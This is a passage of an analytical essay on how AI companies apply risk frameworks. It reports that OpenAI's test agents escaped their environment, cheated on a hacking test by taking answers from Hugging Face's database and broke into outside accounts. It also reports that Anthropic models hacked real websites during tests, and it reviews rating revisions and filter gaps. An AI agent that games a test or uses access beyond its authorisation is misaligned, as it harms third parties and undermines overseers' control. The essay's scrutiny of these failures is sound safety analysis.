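OpenAI seems to have made the opposite error with long-range autonomy. In April 2025, it put this ability in its research tier because it wanted more research and threat modelling before trying to measure the ability rigorously. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products because it was testing how well the agents could hack. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had been trying to cheat on the test and took the answers from Hugging Face's database. They also got into four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not know about the hack until a week after it happened.

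Moving long-range autonomy into the tracked tier might not have prevented this incident. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and only a Critical rating requires them during development. Sol already had a High rating for cybersecurity, and the failure occurred in an internal test, not through the model's release. OpenAI later concluded that its ordinary product safeguards would have prevented the incident. A rule requiring comparable safeguards in internal tests as soon as an escape was plausible would therefore have been more likely to prevent it than a change of category.

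OpenAI also had direct evidence before the attack. Its staff saw models reach the open internet from a test environment in late May, and the evaluation continued after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. CyberScoop reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

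From late May, even someone who demanded a probability could have started estimating one from observations. A plausibility standard could have led OpenAI to isolate and monitor the tests better before May. After that, the company mainly needed someone with the authority to stop the evaluation when a warning came in.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that a company can make a threat a priority and still miss it. Anthropic treats misaligned behaviour as a priority in every risk report. Yet Mowshowitz recounts that when Anthropic reviewed its old tests after OpenAI's disclosure, it found that, without its noticing, its models had had unintended internet access 141,006 times and had hacked real websites in three incidents. Mowshowitz also notes that cyberattacks are not among the report's core threats, which may have left this kind of test with less scrutiny.

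These incidents, none of which was a catastrophe, showed that agents will sometimes attack outside systems without permission. Several threat models had included such attacks as a plausible step, and they have now been observed.

### Anthropic's revised ratings

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, including those at other companies. It had argued that severe, widespread misalignment would be unlikely to arise by accident and easy to spot if it did, but it had less confidence in that argument after the Hugging Face incident, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). Senior staff disagreed about whether to change the rating.

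Anthropic also revised a rating it had already published. Until April 2026, its bioweapon classifiers did not cover the platforms where outside contractors tested and rated its models, although the classifiers were supposed to have been running since May 2025, when it released Opus 4. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors supplying these contractors did not screen them well enough to exclude even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

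Anthropic had another of its models search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

Anthropic nevertheless changed its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractors' platforms, so its coverage claim was wrong, and more careful analysis of the listed threats would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. That conclusion is right, and it also applies to the ASL-3 decision, where Anthropic was cautious about when to require safeguards but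 for eleven months did not apply them everywhere they were needed.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new types of weapon from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. It reports that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold, whereas it would have had trouble ruling out that they met the old one. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a rule to act when a company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold offers little protection if the company can redefine the threshold as its models approach it.

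### Reading a short record

The record consists of a few decisions by two companies and is probably unrepresentative, because a company that decides to do nothing about a worrying test result has no reason to announce that decision. Outsiders learn of it only if something goes wrong and the company discloses it.

Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote the threshold for Astra, ran most of the tests and decided whether the model had met it. But it brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to assess the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. After Anthropic's own incidents, Office of Rep. Casar (2026) objected in September that the company had not released the logs or said how often its models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year.

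Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 check a draft of the August report against internal documents. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised Anthropic for withholding an entire incident. To its credit, Anthropic published these criticisms, but a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent auditor.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the ASL-3 safeguards. If biological attacks using Opus 4 would have been rare even without them, a year without an attack is almost no evidence either that the safeguards worked or that they were unnecessary.

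Researchers could still settle part of the question by repeating the laboratory trial with an unfiltered copy of Opus 4 to see whether it helps people with basic scientific training. If it clearly does not, Anthropic's precaution was a false alarm about the model's ability, and the company would have a better idea of how often its trigger leads it to act too soon.
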